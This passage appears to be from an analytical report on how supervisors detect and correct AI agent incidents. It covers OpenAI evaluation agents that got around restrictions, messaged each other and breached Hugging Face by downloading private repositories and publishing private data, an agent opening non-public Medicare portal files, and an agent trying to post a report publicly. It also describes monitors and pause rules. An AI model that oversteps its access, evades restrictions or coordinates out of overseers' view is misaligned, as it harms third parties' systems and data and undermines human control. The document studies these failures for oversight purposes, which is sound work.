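Hugging Face noticed sooner, but the exact date is unclear from the published accounts. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on Saturday 11 July, in the previous week. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker.

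Identifying the attacker took about nine days. Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere.

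OpenAI began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. This was too late to help Hugging Face, which had contained the attack on its own about six days earlier.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its models to the attack, about nine days after the attack began, or about ten according to Tom's Hardware. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly named its models as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party.

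OpenAI's supervisors failed at either detection or correction, depending on which wrong output we count. They did not detect the attack on Hugging Face until it was over, but before 11 July they had noticed agents getting around restrictions at least three times. In June, staff traced an alert to the right evaluation but made the wrong decision and let the run continue. In July they intervened but misdiagnosed the problem, treating it mainly as a compromised server, and restarted the evaluations within two days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

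The attack came from later runs, so stopping the June run might not have prevented it, but a longer pause of all such evaluations would have. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, whose decisions are in question. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decisions of 27 June and 5 July.

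### The Medicare portal

The second incident was smaller but took much longer to come to light. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November 2026. In Australian Eastern Standard Time, the main events were:

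- **19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in UTC):** the agent enters the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident internally, after a review of past agent runs.
- **10 September, 2:42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **11 September, 2:12 p.m.:** the agency's staff see the email.
- **15 September, 6 p.m.:** the agency takes the portal offline.

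OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least 29 more to tell the agency. The first figure is a maximum because the security team may have found it some days before 12 August. Attribution took no extra time because OpenAI was reviewing its own agents' work.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September, but the first date is in UTC and the second is in Australian time. In a single time zone, the interval was about 83 days.

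| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From first access to OpenAI noticing | 8 days 7 hours (an alert about other activity) | At most 54 days |
| From first access to attribution | About 9 days | At most 54 days |
| From OpenAI noticing to the first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | No stop recorded |
| From first access to notification | About 9 days | About 83 days |

Information Age's timeline has no entry between the agent's access and OpenAI's internal record in August, so the run may have finished. If so, there was no agent left to stop, and the main correction OpenAI could make was to warn the agency so that it could close the weakness. OpenAI noticed the fault but took at least four weeks to give that warning. According to Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged that its protocols "were not up to scratch here".

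The agency then added its own delays. The email sat for about 35 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said staff looked at the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. After staff saw the email, the agency needed another four days to confirm the weakness and take the portal down. By then, the portal had been open to the same kind of access for 88 days.

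The harm seems to have been limited. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage". Still, the files had been read, and neither the company nor the government could undo that.

### Restoring a system and undoing what it did

Software engineers often repair a fault by returning a system to an earlier saved state. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined how far this would help with agents by studying records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems.

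In an example they use to explain their method, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding him in the company's chat program, then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. An engineer could return the agent to its state before the mistake, but the account would still have the wrong name and the wrong person would still have the message.

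Wang and colleagues counted 35 of the 95 runs in which restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A restored agent can also repeat an action it has already taken, such as making a payment.

OpenAI's repair in early July had a similar weakness. Staff rebuilt the server and removed the agents' shared credentials, but the evaluation still contained the tasks that had led agents to look for answers elsewhere. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

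Wang and colleagues also report that in 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

The choice of runs almost guarantees this apparent correction failure rate of 100%. The sample included only failed runs, and a run in which an agent noticed and fixed its error would probably have succeeded. The results also concern agents and tools rather than human supervisors, and a language model (Claude) did the classification.

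Effects on other people's systems are harder still to undo. At Hugging Face, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and placed some private data in public datasets. Hugging Face could make stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but there is no similar remedy for copied private documents.

For actions like these, the supervisor has to intervene before the action takes effect. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed during its own staff's use of Claude Code, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. If the agent had published the report, someone might have read it before it could be deleted.

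### Who can stop a run

At Buncefield, supervisors had to ask another site to stop the fuel. Authority was similarly divided in the two incidents of 2026. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but needed OpenAI to switch them off, and OpenAI could not repair Hugging Face's systems. Neither company could correct the whole problem until it knew about the other's part.

Even within OpenAI, stopping the models took several steps. Staff began to end the evaluation runs on 19 July but did not report until 23 July that all work with the family of research models had been shut down. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found and stopped another version of the model.

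OpenAI is developing tools that can halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

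OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had two weeks' warning in June and it was not enough. The new rule for pausing may matter more. In signal detection terms, it lowers the cut-off for pausing, so staff should let fewer dangerous runs continue but will interrupt more harmless ones.

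### One supervisor and many agents

Those monitors are automated because nobody could read everything the agents do. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. At five seconds per event, a person would need almost 24 hours to read it once, and would still have to work out how the events fitted together. Hugging Face used language models instead and finished in hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own computers.

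Users face a smaller version of the same problem when they run several agents at once. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands after answering 50 requests. Someone supervising ten agents would reach 50 requests after five from each agent. If the decline depends on how many requests a person has answered rather than how long they have worked, adding agents makes it happen sooner.

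The number of runs also affects which incidents come to light. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only by searching billions of past runs, and Information Age's timeline gives no sign that the agency had noticed anything in the 12 weeks before the email.

The known incidents probably make supervisors look better at detection, relative to correction, than they really are. A refinery explosion reveals that somebody missed a false reading, but an agent that reads a file it should not have opened may leave no visible sign. Incidents that nobody notices are missing from both the count of misses and the average time to detection. Failed corrections are more likely to be recorded, because somebody has already noticed the fault.
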